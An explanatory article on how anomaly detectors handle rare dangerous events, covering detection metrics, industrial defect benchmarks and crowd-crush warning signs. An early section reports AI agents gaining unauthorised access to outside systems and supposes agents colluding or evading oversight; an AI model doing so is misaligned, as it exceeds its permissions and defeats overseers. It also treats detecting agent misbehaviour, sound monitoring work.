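# How well anomaly detectors catch rare dangerous events with few or no training examples

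## The problem and the measures used to judge a detector

Anomaly detection is the branch of statistics and machine learning for finding observations that depart from what is normal. Banks use it to find fraudulent card payments, factories to find damaged parts, and network operators to find intruders. Most methods learn from ordinary data because labelled examples of anomalies often do not exist (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020, *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*). In principle, a detector can therefore flag something nobody has recorded before. It is hard to establish how well this works for events that are both very rare and very harmful, because the shortage of examples also makes detectors difficult to test.

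### Two records without the worst case

For *Emergence of collective oscillations in massive human crowds*, Gu, Guiselin and colleagues (2025) filmed the opening of the San Fermín festival in Pamplona, Spain, from surrounding buildings in four different years. Every 6 July, more than 5,000 people pack into the Plaza Consistorial, a square about 50 metres long and 20 wide. By the opening, the average density was close to six people per square metre, and in places it reached nine. Groups of hundreds of people moved together with no control over where they were going. But these crowds were safe, which is partly why the physicists chose them. To compare their measurements with a real crowd crush (injury or death from compression in a dense crowd), they had to use public video of the 2010 Love Parade disaster in Duisburg, Germany.

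So hours of high-resolution footage of a dangerously dense crowd contain no positive example, meaning a recorded case of the event a detector is supposed to catch. Footage from other places adds few. Researchers who compiled a worldwide database counted nearly 12 serious crowd accidents a year between 2010 and 2019, according to UNSW (2023), the Australian university where one of them works. A more recent accident killed 19 people at a religious gathering in West Bengal, India, in October 2026, according to CNA's *19 dead, 25 hurt in stampede at India religious gathering* (2026). With about a dozen accidents a year spread across the world's stations, temples and stadiums, a camera above any one square will probably never record one. Usable recordings are even scarcer than accidents. *Exploring Dense Crowd Dynamics* (2025), a review of the research, cites the difficulty of collecting data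 in dense crowds as one reason field studies are rare.

The second record is a log of what an AI agent did. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands or opening web pages. The log of one task, called an agent trajectory, contains the model's reasoning, its actions, its calls to software tools and the results. In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, searched roughly 481 million transcripts from evaluations, training environments and other internal sources for cases in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found four incidents, or about one for every 120 million transcripts, and Anthropic already knew about all four.

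Those four incidents were serious. But in each of them a single model was pursuing the task it had been given, and Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. Several agents working together in secret toward an end of their own would be a much worse outcome, and the search produced no example of it. (It was not a search for every kind of misbehaviour, either. The first stage filtered for internet access, so a transcript without signs of that would have gone no further.)

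Rare dangerous events, such as crowd crushes and the worst things an agent might do, are events with severe consequences that happen too seldom to provide a useful training set. *A Comprehensive Survey on Rare Event Prediction* (Shyalika, Wickramarachchi and Sheth, 2023) uses the phrase "curse of rarity" for the general problem that even a very large dataset holds little information about the events that matter.

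### Unusual, out of distribution, rare, dangerous

People who write about detectors often use these four words interchangeably, which causes much of the disagreement over what detectors can do.

An observation is unusual, or an anomaly, if it departs from the normal data by some stated measure. Ruff and colleagues define anomalies as the points *x* where *p*(*x*) ≤ τ, where *p* is the probability density of normal data and τ is a small cut-off. This definition doesn't take harm into account. An observation is out of distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different distribution than the training data. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes covariate shift, where the same kinds of thing look different (a sketch of a cat instead of a photograph), from semantic shift, where a new kind of thing appears. An event is rare if it seldom occurs, and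 dangerous if its consequences are harmful.

An event can be unusual, out of distribution or rare without being all three. Ruff and colleagues use cats to show the difference between unusual and out of distribution. A LaPerm, a rare breed, is an unusual cat but still comes from the distribution of cats. A dog comes from a different distribution, even though a dog with the right fur can resemble a particular cat, pixel by pixel, more closely than other cats do. Out-of-distribution events can also be common. When a city replaces a camera with one from another manufacturer, every frame from that day on comes from a new distribution. A rare event can also look ordinary. An employee who steals one file in ten years has done something rare, but the log entry is not unusual if the theft takes the same commands as everybody's daily work.

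The remaining pairs involve danger. The Pamplona crowd was unusual by almost any measure of density or movement, but it was safe. Surviving a deadly cancer for decades is rare but desirable. A selfie uploaded to a program that classifies food is out of distribution but harmless. It is more worrying when something dangerous is in distribution. If a machine had already begun to wear out unnoticed when engineers recorded its "normal" operation, the wear is part of the training distribution, even if it later causes damage.

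Whether something is unusual also depends on the context and on the unit of observation. Six people per square metre is normal in the Plaza Consistorial at noon on 6 July but would be extraordinary there on most other days. Ruff and colleagues call an observation that is abnormal only for its time or place a "contextual anomaly". They call a set of observations that is abnormal together a "group anomaly", even though each member may be normal alone. Group anomalies matter for agents. Reading a password file, opening a network connection and sending data might each occur in thousands of innocent tasks, and only the sequence would give cause for concern, so a detector that scores one action at a time would miss it.

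Somebody therefore has to choose which features to measure. Emmott, Das and colleagues (2015) point out in *A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem* that, without labels, this choice is a user's only way to define the task.

### From scores to alarms

A detector gives each observation an anomaly score, with higher scores meaning more anomalous. A common score is −log *p*(*x*), where *p*(*x*) is the density of normal data at *x*, so the score rises as the density falls. The operator sets a threshold, and any score above it raises an alarm.

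Suppose a camera has recorded 10,000 one-minute clips, and reviewers have checked them all and judged 20 to show a dangerous event. The counts below are invented.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous event | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Ordinary | 499 | 9,481 | 9,980 |
| Total | 515 | 9,485 | 10,000 |

In this example, a detector checks 10,000 observations, 20 of which are real events. Recall is the share of real events that raise an alarm, here 16 out of 20, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of ordinary observations that raise an alarm, here 499 out of 9,980, or 5%. Precision is the share of alarms that are real events, here 16 out of 515, or about 3%. A guard who answered every alarm would find one real event in about 32 call-outs. Although the recall and false-positive rate sound respectable, precision is low because the base rate, the share of all observations that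 are real events, is only 0.2%.

Accuracy is nearly useless here because a detector that never raised an alarm would classify about 99.8% of the clips correctly, compared with about 95% for the detector in the table.

Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate, so a single table describes a detector at only one setting. To summarize performance across all settings, researchers usually report the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous item scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is chance. In the example, pairing each dangerous clip with each ordinary one gives 20 × 9,980 = 199,600 pairs. If the dangerous clip scores higher in 187,624 of them, the AUROC is 0.94.

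AUROC does not measure how well a detector performs at the threshold used in practice. The table above is compatible with any AUROC from 0.76 to 0.99, depending on how the scores are distributed on either side of the threshold. AUROC also does not depend on the base rate. If the dangerous clips were a hundred times rarer but scored in the same way, it would stay at 0.94 while precision fell sharply. The area under the precision-recall curve, also called average precision, does depend on the base rate, and some studies report it as well. Readers of the original papers may need to check what a high score means and which items count as positives, because Yang and colleagues describe a convention in which a high score means normal and the normal items are the positives.

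If the camera had never recorded a dangerous event, the top row of the table would contain only zeros. The operator could still compute the false-positive rate from the second row, or set it in advance by placing the threshold so that 1% of ordinary clips exceed it. But the operator could not compute recall, because it depends on how dangerous events would have scored, which can't be determined from ordinary footage. Any recall figure for an event that has never been recorded must come from something else, such as a simulation, a staged event or a different kind of anomaly.

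### What a detector has to learn from

Published results come from quite different training conditions, and the field's names for them are a mess. Many papers call training on normal data alone "semi-supervised". Ruff and colleagues consider that usage confusing and keep the word for a mixture of labelled and unlabelled data. Others call it "unsupervised", which *A Survey on Video Anomaly Detection via Deep Learning* (2025) treats as a mistake, on the ground that somebody had to know which data were normal. It is safer to ask what the training data contained:

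- Normal data only. The developer trains on recordings believed to contain no anomalies. Ruff and colleagues remark that data known with confidence to be clean are rather rare in practice.
- Unlabelled mixtures. The recordings include an unknown share of anomalies, and nobody has marked them. The larger the share, the more the detector's picture of normality shifts to include them.
- Weak labels. Somebody has labelled the data coarsely or with errors. In video work this usually means a label for a whole clip ("there is a fight somewhere in here") without the moment at which the event occurs.
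- A few positives. The developer has some recorded anomalies, far too few to represent everything that could go wrong. *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection* (2026), a benchmark study, counts this as a form of weak supervision too, under the name "incomplete".
- Full labels. Every item carries a correct label, normal or anomalous, and the task becomes ordinary classification. *Deep Learning for Video Anomaly Detection* (2024) puts the detection of violence in video under this heading.

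Even a few positive examples can improve detection considerably, most reliably for events of the same kind. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2020) warns that anomalies vary so much that new ones may lie outside the range of the examples given. For an event that has never been recorded, only the first two conditions are available, and they are nearly the same, since a detector can learn nothing about the event from an unlabelled archive that does not contain it. A good result with clip-level labels of fights and robberies is evidence about detecting those events. It may also be evidence about detecting crowd crushes, but that needs an argument.

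### Three ways to proceed without examples

One approach is to train a detector on ordinary data alone. The detector, called a normality model, raises an alarm when new data departs far from the ordinary, so nobody has to foresee what form the danger will take.

Another approach is to measure a known warning sign, a quantity that the mechanism behind the danger changes before harm occurs. For instance, Gu and colleagues propose watching dense crowds for the onset of slow collective oscillations, which a computer can detect in raw video without any record of past disasters.

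The last approach is to supply the missing examples by simulating the event, staging it, or substituting unusual data from elsewhere. Ruff and colleagues describe the substitution method, called outlier exposure, in which a developer might use stock photographs in place of the missing anomalies.

These approaches can be combined, but their supporters disagree about several things, most basically whether dangerous events look unusual. A normality model works only if they do. Emmott and colleagues call this the "outliers-as-targets" assumption and observe that it fails when the targets resemble normal points, as they do when an adversary is trying to blend in. A warning sign doesn't depend on this assumption, but it does require somebody to have understood the mechanism correctly. Emmott and colleagues even say that anyone who knew which features described the target would not need an anomaly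 detector.

A second dispute is whether a high benchmark score means that a detector catches the events people care about. Benchmarks contain only the anomalies that somebody managed to collect, and anomalies are usually much more common in benchmarks than in practice. Emmott and colleagues found that anomalies made up 1% to 10% of the data in most published experiments, whereas estimates for many security applications run from one in 100,000 to one in a million. This gap leads to a third dispute, over whether any realistic false-positive rate leaves an operator with a list of alarms short enough to read when real anomalies are so rare.

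Finally, even a correct alarm may not help in practice, because somebody has to receive it, believe it and have time to act. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, ask for detectors with high recall and few false alarms to prevent alarm fatigue, in which operators who have answered too many false alarms stop taking alarms seriously. They also want detectors to help separate potentially hazardous anomalies from those that are only a nuisance, which an anomaly score alone does not do.

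## The case for learning what is normal and flagging departures

Factories, streets and computer networks constantly produce ordinary data, so it can be collected without waiting for a disaster. Supporters of normality models cite this advantage and add that nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong. In *From Benchmarks to Reality*, Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) make this case for factories that photograph their products to find faulty ones. They say that engineers can hardly identify every cause of failure or every resulting defect before a production line starts running, but pictures of sound products are easy to take and need no tedious labelling.

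A few recorded anomalies don't remove the difficulty, since the next one may be of another kind. Ruff and colleagues point out that producing more on purpose is usually not an option. Breaking machines to record their failures is expensive, and deliberately causing a crowd crush would be indefensible. Normal behaviour also varies a great deal, but every further day of recording shows more of that variation.

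In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues proposed using anomaly detectors to warn the operators of powerful AI systems about hazards. They expected that such systems would one day have to be run as carefully as nuclear power plants or air traffic control. Their argument is most persuasive for deliberate misuse. Somebody who wants to misuse an AI system has a reason to try a new strategy, since familiar ones are easier to recognise and block. A detector that flags departures from normal use might catch a strategy that isn't on any list of known misuses, and it could then trigger a fail-safe and pass the case to a person. Hendrycks and colleagues didn't think the tools of 2021 were good enough to do this. Researchers had trouble finding features that worked for anomalies nobody had seen before, and detectors for large images could not even reliably flag random noise.

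### The density rule and when it is optimal

The density rule builds a detector from Ruff and colleagues' definition of an anomaly. It estimates the density of normal data, *p*(*x*), and raises an alarm wherever that density is at or below the threshold τ. The rule relies on what they call the concentration assumption, that normal data lie mostly in a small part of the feature space (the space of all possible measurements), while anomalies may turn up anywhere. To set τ, the developer picks an acceptable false-positive rate α and looks for the smallest region that holds at least 1 − α of the normal data. Any point outside that region raises an alarm.

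To see why the developer wants the smallest region, suppose dangerous events have their own density, *q*(*x*). A detector raises alarms in some region of the feature space. Adding a small patch to that region increases recall in proportion to *q*(*x*) and the false-positive rate in proportion to *p*(*x*). The developer therefore gets the most recall at a given false-positive rate by adding the patches with the highest ratio *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*) first. Statisticians call this the likelihood-ratio test. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other detector with the same false-positive rate has higher recall.

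Nobody can compute this ratio for an event that has never happened, because *q* is unknown. But suppose that dangerous events fall evenly over a feature space of volume *V*. Then *q*(*x*) = 1/*V* everywhere, and

*q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*) = 1/(*V* · *p*(*x*)),

which is large exactly where *p*(*x*) is small. Raising an alarm when the ratio is at least *k* is the same as raising one when *p*(*x*) ≤ 1/(*kV*). So the density rule is the likelihood-ratio test, with τ = 1/(*kV*). Dangerous events don't have to be perfectly even for this to work. The two rules also agree if the ratio falls steadily as *p*(*x*) rises, for example when dangerous events are most common where normal data are scarcest. If dangerous events cluster where normal data are dense, the guarantee no longer holds.

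Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, turned the rule into an ordinary classification problem. The user first chooses a reference distribution μ. The detector measures the density of the recorded data relative to μ, written *h*(*x*), and flags *x* when *h*(*x*) ≤ ρ. In practice, the user labels the recorded data "normal", draws artificial points from μ, labels those "anomalous" and trains a classifier to tell the two apart. If the recorded data have a total weight of 1/(1 + ρ) and the artificial points a total weight of ρ/(1 + ρ), the probability that a point at *x* is a recorded one is

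*h*(*x*)/(*h*(*x*) + ρ).

This exceeds one half exactly when *h*(*x*) > ρ, so the best possible classifier draws the same boundary as the density rule.

In this framework, choosing μ means guessing where anomalies occur. Steinwart and colleagues observe that many popular methods implicitly assume that anomalies are spread evenly, which leaves the user only the threshold to choose. Ruff and colleagues describe this as a default "uninformative" assumption, but what it implies depends on which quantity is measured. If anomalies are spread evenly over speeds from 1 to 10 metres per second, half are faster than 5.5 metres per second. If they are spread evenly over the time taken to cover a metre, for the same range of speeds, half are faster than about 1.8 metres per second.

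Steinwart and colleagues also worked out the best μ and ρ for an unlabelled archive that contains some anomalies. The rule makes as few errors as any classifier could if μ is the true distribution of the anomalies and ρ is twice their share of the data. Without labels, the user has to guess both.

### A worked example with walking speeds

Suppose, for illustration, that the speeds of people crossing a station hall are normally distributed, with a mean of 1.3 metres per second and a standard deviation of 0.2. An alarm set at three standard deviations goes off below 0.7 and above 1.9 metres per second. The density at those limits is about 0.022, which gives an anomaly score −log *p*(*x*) of about 3.8, using natural logarithms. About 27 in every 10,000 ordinary walkers fall outside the limits and set off false alarms.

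A runner at 3 metres per second is 8.5 standard deviations above the mean and has an anomaly score of about 35. The detector catches the runner even if nobody ran in the training data. It would also flag someone who has collapsed or stopped to read the departures board.

To check the optimality result, suppose dangerous speeds are spread evenly between 0 and 10 metres per second. The detector misses only those between 0.7 and 1.9, so its recall is 88%. A detector that flagged only fast people, with the same false-positive rate, would have a threshold of about 1.86 metres per second. It would miss every dangerous speed below that, so its recall would be about 81%.

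The false-positive rate of 0.27% holds only if speeds follow a bell curve, and real speeds may not follow it so far from the mean. Measuring the rate by counting real walkers would take a lot of data, since only about three in 1,000 would lie beyond the limits. Goix, Sabourin and Clémençon (2015), in *Sparse Representation of Multivariate Extremes with Applications to Anomaly Detection*, describe the general problem that a finite sample contains too little information about very rare values. They use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that models the largest observations instead of the average ones. Their detector also learns which measurements tend to be extreme together, so it doesn't have to treat every extreme observation as an anomaly. They suggest using it where false alarms are very costly, as in aircraft maintenance.

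### Methods for images and other complex data

The number of examples that classical density estimation needs grows exponentially with the number of features, and a photograph can have millions of features. Many detectors therefore avoid estimating the full density *p*(*x*).

One alternative is to learn only the boundary around the normal data. Support vector data description (SVDD) fits the smallest ball that holds most of the training points. For a ball with centre *c* and radius *R*, it minimises

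*R*² + (1/(ν*n*)) Σ max(0, ‖*x*ᵢ − *c*‖² − *R*²),

where *n* is the number of training points *x*ᵢ. The first term shrinks the ball and the second adds a penalty for each point left outside. The setting ν caps the share of training points outside the ball, so it roughly fixes the false-positive rate. The reason for shrinking the ball is the same as before: if anomalies fall evenly over the feature space, a smaller ball contains fewer of them.

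A ball is usually too simple a shape for the raw data. The one-class support vector machine (one-class SVM) first maps the data into a richer feature space using a kernel, a function that measures how similar two points are. It then finds the flat surface that separates the data from the origin by the widest margin. With the most common kernel, this gives the same boundary as support vector data description (SVDD) in that feature space. In the original space, the boundary can follow a curved or irregular cloud of points.

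Deep SVDD replaces the kernel with a neural network φ and trains it to minimise the average of ‖φ(*x*ᵢ) − *c*‖², so that normal inputs land close to *c*. The network could learn to send every input to *c*, which would give a perfect training score but a detector that flags nothing. Developers prevent this with measures such as restricting the network's design, keeping pretrained features fixed or adding examples of anomalies.

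Steinwart and colleagues tested their own classifier against a one-class SVM and two other density methods on 16 months of outgoing traffic from one computer. They summarised each hour in 12 features, such as the number of sessions and the average number of bytes per session. Their classifier and a mixture of bell curves did much better than the one-class SVM and a single bell curve at nearly every threshold. But the "anomalies" in this test were random points spread evenly over the feature space. The result is evidence about catching intruders only if intrusions are spread in a similar way. (Steinwart and colleagues also warn that the comparison may be unfair to the one-class SVM, which has no reference distribution.)

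Another family of methods relies on reconstruction. An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks, an encoder that compresses the input into a short code and a decoder that rebuilds the input from the code. After training on normal data, the pair should rebuild normal inputs well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the anomaly score is the squared difference between the input and its reconstruction. The code must be short because a network with enough room could copy any input, defects included. Even with compression, the autoencoder rebuilds some anomalies well enough that they escape detection. Prediction error works similarly for data that unfold over time. For example, a network predicts the next video frame from the previous ones, and the score is the size of its error.

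The third family compares each new input with stored normal examples. For *n* stored points in *d* dimensions, a nearest neighbour at distance *r* implies a density roughly proportional to 1/(*n* *r*ᵈ), so a large distance means a low density. Comparing raw pixels works poorly because a small change in the background can make an image rare without making it interesting, as *Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection* (Hoshen, 2023) explains. Features from a network trained on a large collection of other images are more useful because images with similar content get similar values. Hoshen describes an experiment in which Bergman and colleagues scored each test image by its average distance to the two nearest training images in such a feature space. This simple method beat the best detectors of the time and also worked on aerial and scientific images unlike those the network had learned from.

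Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues (2026), in *SuperADD*, use a more elaborate version to find and outline defects in products:

1. They run most of the defect-free training images through DINOv3, a pretrained vision network with about 840 million parameters, and collect features for each small patch of the image at four depths in the network.
2. They store a varied selection of these features in a memory bank and discard near-duplicates.
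3. For a new image, they measure the distance from each patch to its nearest stored neighbour and average the results from the four depths. This average is the patch's anomaly score.
4. They score the remaining eighth of the training images in the same way, find the value that 95% of the scores fall below, and multiply it by a constant between 1.3 and 1.5 to get the threshold.

None of these steps trains the network or needs a picture of a defect. But the method's predecessor, SuperAD, set each product's threshold using labelled defects from the test data, which would be impossible for an event nobody has recorded. Roming and colleagues chose the range for the constant because it worked well in their experiments, so labelled defects may still have influenced the threshold somewhat.

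### Results from industrial inspection

Normality models have been most successful in industrial inspection. According to *A Survey of Recent Advances in Industrial Anomaly Detection* by Jiang, Hu and Zheng, researchers had settled by 2023 on training a separate detector for each product using only defect-free images. More recent work relies increasingly on large pretrained models that transfer from one product to another.

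The standard benchmark was MVTec AD, from the machine-vision company MVTec. It contains 3,629 defect-free training images of 15 products and 1,725 test images, of which 1,258 show defects of 73 types, according to *MIAD* (2022). *Kaputt* (Höfer, Henning and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best detectors now reach AUROC scores of up to 99.9% on benchmarks of this kind. These detectors were trained without any examples of defects, so the scores are strong evidence that the approach can work.

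But the benchmark had become so easy that it no longer separated good methods from better ones. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) introduced a successor with more than 8,000 images of eight products. It includes transparent and overlapping objects, products that vary a lot even when they have no defects, and extremely small defects. The leading methods tested on it averaged less than 60% on AU-PRO, which measures how fully a detector marks each defective area.

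Contests on the new dataset use the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number (their harmonic mean), here counted over pixels. PatchCore, a nearest-neighbour method that had nearly saturated the old benchmark, scored 3.7%. The winner of the 2025 contest reached 53.81%, and Roming and colleagues raised this to 57.42% in 2026. Their results vary widely between products:

| Product | F1, same lighting as in training | F1, mixed lighting |
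|---|---|---|
| Fabric | 88.47% | 86.14% |
| Rice | 73.83% | 74.32% |
| Walnuts | 70.88% | 68.84% |
| Fruit jelly | 68.03% | 67.75% |
| Vial | 64.37% | 63.52% |
| Sheet metal | 55.74% | 55.47% |
| Wall plugs | 26.43% | 18.38% |
| Can | 11.59% | 0.38% |
| Mean | 57.42% | 54.35% |

The 99.9% is an AUROC and the 57% is an F1 score, so the gap between them doesn't show how far performance fell. A badly placed threshold can ruin an F1 score but doesn't affect AUROC, which needs no threshold. F1 also falls when a detector marks only part of a scratch, even though an inspector would still find the scratch. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) allows a fairer comparison because it reports AUROC for whole images on the public test set of MVTec AD 2. INP-Former is a reconstruction method, and four of the top five entries in the 2025 contest built on it. In the better of two configurations, it averaged 65.75%,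 reaching 91.65% on vials but only 50.65% on cans and 44.07% on wall plugs, which is no better than guessing. The drop is therefore large even when both scores are AUROC, though the best current methods may do better, since the contest entries added refinements that this version lacks.

Changes in lighting explain little of the difficulty for the newest methods, because most of it was already there under the original lighting. Mixed lighting lowered the score of Roming and colleagues' detector by only about three points on average, although its score on cans fell almost to zero. The detector often missed very thin scratches, a single hair in fruit jelly and missing parts, such as a piece broken off a wall plug. It reliably caught large defects, such as a scrap of fabric lying on top of the cloth. It also found tiny defects in rice and walnuts, so small size alone doesn't explain the misses.

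The old scores therefore depended partly on the defects and conditions in the benchmark. In *Beyond Academic Benchmarks*, Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues (2025) criticize popular datasets for using controlled laboratory conditions and deliberately made defects, and report that new methods often fail in real production. The approach has kept improving, however. PatchCore and the method of Roming and colleagues both measure distances to stored normal features, but PatchCore scored 3.7% and the newer method scored 57.42%. The newer method uses stronger pretrained features and several other refinements, and still trains without any examples of defects.

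Better features may not be enough when normal items vary too much. *Kaputt* tests defect detection on goods in a logistics setting, where the items and their poses change constantly. Neither anomaly detectors nor general vision-language models exceeded 56.96% AUROC. One reason was that the detectors had few undamaged examples of the particular item being inspected, which can happen even when normal data is plentiful overall.

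Hoshen argues that adding more features can make detection worse. For example, a detector trained on photographs of ordinary birds might have to notice birds with very long beaks. Its features must include beak length, but the developer doesn't know that in advance and so includes everything that might matter. Normal variation in species, pose and background then obscures the difference in the beaks. In a simplified mathematical model, the gap between recall and the false-positive rate shrinks in proportion to 1/√*d* as the number of attributes *d* grows, so going from 4 attributes to 100 would cut it to a fifth.

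Hoshen thinks industrial inspection largely avoids this problem because engineers know their systems and how they tend to fail, so they can choose suitable features even without labelled pictures of the failures.

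## The case for measuring a known warning sign: the physics of crowd crushes

Measuring a known warning sign is the extreme case of engineers choosing a detector's features, because the detector tracks only one quantity. It can ignore clothing, weather and anything else that varies in pictures of a crowd.

The case for measuring a known warning sign is strongest when the danger has a physical mechanism. Tightly packed bodies transmit force in much the same way in Mecca as in Duisburg, so a sign found in one crowd has a fair chance of appearing in another. Researchers can study the sign in dense but safe crowds, then check it against only a few recorded disasters. They identified crowd pressure as a possible sign of a coming crush from video of a single disaster, and slow collective oscillation as another from safe crowds in Pamplona.

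An alarm based on a known sign of dangerous compression gives the operator a reason to slow the inflow or open a gate, whereas a high anomaly score means only that the scene is unusual. The alarm also remains useful in places where the sign is common. An anomaly detector trained on footage of a square where the crowd sways dangerously every summer would treat the swaying as normal.

### How a crush kills, and why average density misleads

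Most people who die in a crush suffocate. The engineer John Fruin attributed "virtually all crowd deaths" to compressive asphyxia, in which force on the torso keeps the lungs from expanding (Harding, Gwynne and Amos, *An early warning method for crush*, 2010). Forces above about 1,500 newtons, roughly the weight of 150 kilograms, could be fatal. The combined force of many small pushes can reach that level, and it has bent steel barriers in past disasters.

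People also suffocate after falling. Helbing and Mukerji (2012), in *Crowd Disasters as Systemic Failures*, used public videos and documents to reconstruct the Love Parade disaster, which killed 21 people and injured more than 500. The crowd on the entrance ramp was barely moving forward. Many people were trying to reach a narrow staircase, but most of the victims lay some way from it, which doesn't fit the idea that they were crushed in a rush for the stairs. Helbing and Mukerji conclude that forces passing from body to body made people lose their balance. Others then fell over them, and the people at the bottom of the pile could not breathe.

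A camera can't measure the force on somebody's chest, so a detector has to rely on something visible that rises with it. Density is the obvious candidate, but averaging it over a large area can hide the danger. People died on the ramp at the Love Parade even though, by Helbing and Mukerji's estimate, the grounds held at most about 175,000 people at once, well below the approved 250,000.

Averages also mislead over small areas. In the Hajj crowd described below, the highest local densities were about twice the average. Even a correctly measured high density does not separate deadly crowds from safe ones. *Exploring Dense Crowd Dynamics* points out that most dense crowds disperse without an accident and the triggers of many accidents remain unclear.

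### Crowd pressure and the 2006 Hajj disaster

On 12 January 2006 a crowd disaster killed more than 340 pilgrims at the entrance to the Jamarat Bridge in Mina, near Mecca, where up to three million people performed a stoning ritual within 24 hours. Cameras filmed an area of about 28 by 22 metres in front of the entrance. In *The Dynamics of Crowd Disasters*, Helbing, Johansson and Al-Abideen used software to extract pedestrians' positions and velocities eight times a second from 45 minutes of this video. They obtained more than 30 million measurements from the central 20 by 14 metres. The software was about 95% accurate in field tests.

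The crowd moved smoothly until about 11:53, when stop-and-go waves set in. The waves came about every 45 seconds and lasted more than 20 minutes. Just before they began, the flow out of the area had dropped below 0.8 people per second for each metre of width. Helbing and colleagues describe a feedback that makes such a drop dangerous. Once the local density passes six people per square metre, the local flow falls to a third or less. More people then arrive than leave, so the crowd compresses further.

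At about 12:19 the motion changed again. Helbing, Johansson and Al-Abideen report in *Crowd turbulence* (2007) that people were now so tightly packed that the crowd carried them in every direction, sometimes for 12 metres or more. Some stumbled, and those behind them could not stop. The accident began about ten minutes after this second change and more than half an hour after the first. It happened where a planner would not have expected it, on flat, fairly open ground with few people walking the other way.

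The researchers noticed both changes when they played the video at ten times normal speed, and they consider watching it in real time a poor way to spot trouble. They proposed that a computer should calculate a quantity they called "pressure", now usually known as crowd pressure:

*P* = *ρ* · Var(*V*),

where *ρ* is the local density and Var(*V*) is the variance of the local velocity, the average squared difference from the mean velocity. Density has units of 1/m² and variance has units of m²/s², so crowd pressure has units of 1/s².

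Suppose that seven people stand on each square metre and that a camera measures the velocity at five nearby spots. To keep the arithmetic simple, everybody is moving in the same direction, at 0.22, 0.26, 0.30, 0.34 and 0.38 metres per second. The mean is 0.30. The squared differences from it are 0.0064, 0.0016, 0, 0.0016 and 0.0064, which average 0.0032 m²/s². The crowd pressure is therefore

7/m² × 0.0032 m²/s² = 0.0224/s².

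In the Hajj video, the irregular motion began when crowd pressure passed 0.02/s², and the accident began when the pressure peaked. Crowd pressure is zero at any density if everyone moves at the same velocity. Otherwise, doubling the density doubles the pressure, and doubling the spread of velocities quadruples it.

*Modeling Crowd Turbulence by Many-Particle Simulations* (2007) simulated a crowd in which pressure also stayed low as density rose, then suddenly shot up. A sharp jump helps a detector because the exact threshold matters less. But the simulated pedestrians could not fall, so the simulation can't show how often such a jump leads to deaths.

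The evidence for the ten-minute lead is also limited. Helbing and colleagues derived the threshold from the same disaster it would have predicted, and their only comparison was the 2005 Hajj at the same spot, when crowd pressure stayed lower and no accident occurred. Their shorter paper uses slightly different measures and puts the first warning signs at 12:16 and the accident at 12:28. The organisers made many changes before the next Hajj, including to the routes, the schedule and the shape of the site, so its safe outcome is weak evidence of whether crowd pressure works as an alarm.

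### The swaying crowd in Pamplona

Gu and colleagues saw the square fill steadily in the hour before the San Fermín festival opened. At first, people moved little. About 30 minutes before the opening, when the average density reached 4.0 ± 0.5 people per square metre, their behaviour changed abruptly. The average squared velocity began to climb, and people spread over more than ten metres began moving in similar directions. According to the University of Montpellier's *The movements of a crowd are not chaotic but predictable*, roughly 500 people, weighing several dozen tonnes in total, were moving together.

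People followed roughly circular paths and returned close to where they started about every 18 seconds. No music or signal set this rhythm, and it is far slower than any movement of a single human body. Clockwise and anticlockwise motion were equally common.

The period seems to depend on how much room the crowd has. After the opening, a security team split the crowd, which was 23.1 metres across at its narrowest, into parts 10.0 and 9.1 metres across, and both oscillated faster. Gu and colleagues found that the frequency was inversely proportional to the width, so a crowd 10 metres across should complete a cycle in about 8 seconds.

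To explain the motion, they treated the crowd as a continuous material and wrote down Newton's second law for it:

d*v*/d*t* = −*γv* + *p* − *ku*.

Here *u* is the distance the crowd has shifted from its resting position and *v* is its velocity. The term *γv* is drag, *ku* is the force with which walls and neighbours push the crowd back, and *p* is the push of people's feet against the ground. This push changes too:

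d*p*/d*t* = −*γ*ₚ*p* + *γ*ₚ*βv* − *α*²(*p* × *v*) × *p*.

Without the other terms, the push fades at the rate *γ*ₚ. The term with *β* strengthens the push in the direction the crowd is moving, and the last term turns it away from that direction. As long as *β* is smaller than *γ* + *k*/*γ*ₚ, any disturbance dies out and the crowd stands still. Above that value, standing still is unstable, and the velocity and the push rotate, each changing in response to the other. If *β* grows as the crowd gets denser, the oscillation will start at a definite density, as it did in Pamplona.

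The equations reproduce the onset, the circular paths and the effect of width. They don't explain why people's feet would push this way, and Physics Today's *Dense crowds follow their own rules* (2025) calls the physical origin of the last term "still murky".

The comparison with the Love Parade disaster matters most for safety. Gu and colleagues analysed two surveillance clips, 102 and 25 seconds long, and found the same circular oscillation. This was a good test because they had developed their method on a different crowd, but it was a small one. They could not correct the clips for perspective, and they estimated the density, 8 ± 1 people per square metre, from one hand-marked frame. They also took the crowd's width, 11 metres, to be the extent of the oscillating region, so the agreement with the width rule is weaker evidence than the Pamplona measurements.

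### How the proposed monitor works

The analysis that Gu and colleagues propose to run on live video works as follows:

1. Map each frame onto a plan of the ground, using four reference points and a satellite image. Mask any flags and balloons that hide the crowd.
2. Divide the picture into windows about 1.5 metres wide and compare frames about half a second apart. In each window, find the shift that best lines up the two patterns. The shift divided by the time gives the local velocity.
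3. For each window, take three minutes of velocities and compute their Fourier transform, which breaks the motion down into oscillations of different frequencies.
4. Square the strength of each frequency and average the results over all windows. This gives the power spectrum, which shows how much of the crowd's energy of motion belongs to each frequency.
5. Look for a peak away from zero. A loose crowd has none, but the dense crowd in Pamplona had a clear peak at 0.35 radians per second, or one cycle every 18 seconds.
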